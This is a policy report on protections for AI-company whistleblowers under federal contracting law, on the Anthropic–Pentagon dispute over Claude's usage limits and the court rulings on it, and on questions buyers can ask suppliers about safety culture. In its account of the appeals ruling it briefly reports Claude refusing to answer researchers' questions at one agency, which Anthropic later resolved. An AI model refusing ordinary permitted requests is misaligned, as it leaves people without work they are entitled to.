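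According to the Small Business Administration, employees can take their reports to an inspector general (a department's internal watchdog), a member of Congress, the official who oversees the contract, or a manager at their own company who is responsible for investigating misconduct. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the law would not protect an OpenAI researcher who warned only METR.

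It is unclear how many people at an AI company the law covers. The text refers to any employee of a contractor and does not require the reported danger to come from the government's project. But Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* describes the law as covering people who work on federal contracts. A researcher who trains models and never deals with government customers might have to argue in court that the law covers them. The law also makes an exception for work connected with intelligence agencies, which use some of these models.

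A parallel provision of the U.S. Code for Defense Department and NASA contractors also covers dangers to public health or safety. Under *3.903 Policy* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, a contractor generally cannot justify a reprisal by saying a government official asked for it.

In November 2026, President Trump told contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks them for information about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. The instruction cannot override whistleblower laws, but it may make employees more nervous about approaching Congress.

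### Confidentiality agreements

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) requires agencies to include a clause on confidentiality agreements in all contracts except those with individuals for personal services. The National Law Review explains that the clause bans agreements that stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the authorities. The clause applies to commercial products, including off-the-shelf AI models.

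The clause would have fixed only part of the problem with OpenAI's old exit agreement. It protects reports to the authorities, so it would not have applied to the lifelong ban on public criticism. It also does not mention safety, so someone reporting a dangerous model would have to describe the problem as waste, fraud or abuse. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017) exempts agreements that arise from civil litigation. A company that settles a retaliation lawsuit in return for silence may therefore comply with the rules.

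The Pentagon often buys new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, was one. FAR clauses do not apply to these agreements automatically, so the Pentagon must negotiate any it wants. It is less clear whether the whistleblower laws, which refer to contracts and grants, cover these agreements.

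In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the FAR to remove provisions that no statute requires. Both protections are statutory, so the rewrite cannot abolish them. But agencies have been using shortened interim versions of the rules, so a buyer should check that its contract includes the clauses.

### White House guidance on buying AI

The White House budget office issued two memos on buying AI in 2025. The first, in April, told agencies to protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier, but exempted national security systems. The second, in December, followed an executive order against "woke AI" and told agencies to require language models to be truthful and politically neutral. It also requires agencies to ask for documents such as the supplier's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's testing and limits.

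Neither memo tells agencies to ask how a supplier treats employees who object. Agencies could still ask, because contracting officers must already check that a supplier has a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics.

### What the Pentagon demanded and why Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

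In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

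On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

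The Pentagon had a serious argument that commanders cannot safely rely on software that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier may decline the government's business but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

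That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. But it is not a good reason to forbid other military suppliers, such as a company that makes army boots, from using Claude for their accounting.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin blocked the designation under the first law and most of the agency bans that followed Trump's order, but left agencies free to choose other suppliers for lawful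 reasons.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law requires only a reasonable concern about the product, even if the supplier has no hostile motive. The judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems.

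At a hearing in May, a judge who later joined the majority worried that the model was "still unpredictable", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Every AI developer's models are unpredictable to some degree, so this doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The dissenting judge called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

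On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

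For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, and contractors that use Claude in their government work risk breaching their contracts. Michael said on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

### What the dispute reveals about safety culture

The narrow lesson of the dispute is that a buyer may penalise a supplier for limiting its products. An AI company considering such a limit cannot assume that large customers will value it, and may have to treat it as a commercial cost.

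It is less certain that the limits alone brought the penalty. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, Lin's explanation that the government was punishing public criticism is more convincing. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Outsiders would need to see both companies' contracts to judge whether the terms are equally strict.

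One of the Pentagon's complaints bears more directly on safety culture. Michael's memo justifying the designation faulted Anthropic because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later traced this to a remark one executive had made to another supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. US nuclear regulators regard a questioning attitude as a sign of a good safety culture. Suppliers that have read the memo may tell their staff not to ask such questions in front of customers.

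Anthropic's refusal is only indirect evidence of its internal culture, because the dispute was about what a customer could do with a finished model. Like OpenAI's training pauses, the refusal involved enough sacrifice to be better evidence than a policy statement. But it does not show whether an Anthropic tester who finds something dangerous can delay a release, or what happens to her career afterwards. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally in the same month, which shows that a company can be firm with a customer while giving itself more freedom. The refusal had a commercial benefit too. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the dispute led to a surge in public use of Claude.

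A company that accepts all lawful uses of its AI may believe that elected governments should decide how it is used, and it may treat its own dissenters well. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which both supply the Pentagon, filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. How the two companies treat those employees over the following year will be more direct evidence of their cultures than their contract terms.

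### Questions for a supplier

A buyer that wants to know about a supplier's culture has to ask about it separately. The table is this report's own example of how to do that, not an official form.

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Have you asked anyone who left in the past five years to limit what they say about safety? | Every standard exit agreement from that period, and a signed statement listing any different terms | Supplying only the current form and leaving out individual settlements |
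| How many safety concerns did staff report last year, and what happened to them? | An anonymised log with the team, the dates of report and reply, and the outcome | One total that includes complaints about pay and harassment |
| Who can stop a release, and when did they last do so? | A named post, and minutes of a decision to delay a release or attach conditions to it | Citing a delay to a product that was not ready anyway |
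| Do the people who test your models feel free to object? | The questionnaire, response rate and results for those teams over at least two years | A company-wide average |
| How soon will you tell us about an incident? | A deadline in the contract, and the dates of occurrence, discovery and notice for last year's incidents | Starting the clock only when the company "confirms" an incident |

The buyer should make the supplier's answers part of the contract. A supplier that knowingly lied to a federal agency could then have to pay three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, if the lie mattered to the agency's decision to pay. A private buyer could sue for breach of contract. Neither remedy helps much if the question was vague, so most of the evidence in the table consists of dates and documents.

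### How much a buyer can enforce

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so cancelling it would have done little harm. Hegseth's announcement was frightening because it threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor, and Lin ruled that he had no authority to do that. A hospital group or a city council can threaten only to withdraw its own spending.

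A customer's threat to leave is weak when there are few good alternatives. By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. Yet the military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic collapsed, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. If the Pentagon finds it hard to give up a supplier, that supplier has little reason to fear losing a smaller customer.

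Buyers have even less leverage when they need a product urgently. An agency that needs a system working next month will not wait for two years of survey results. It could sign the contract now and make renewal depend on the results, but by then its staff may rely on the product so much that it renews regardless. Buyers will probably have more success asking for information the supplier can easily provide, such as incident dates, than demanding to interview its engineers.

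Agencies would have more influence if they bargained together. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, agreed with Anthropic in 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The GSA could ask every AI supplier the same questions once, before agencies start to depend on the products.

Suppliers will want to keep their answers confidential, often with good reason, because a detailed log could identify the people who reported concerns. But if ten agencies each sign a separate secrecy agreement, none of them can notice that a supplier gave two agencies different dates for the same incident. A buyer bound by such an agreement can decline to buy if it finds something alarming, but it cannot warn the next customer. Federal contracts should at least let agencies share the answers with each other and with inspectors general. Private buyers would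 still have to start from public ratings and whatever each supplier agreed to tell them.
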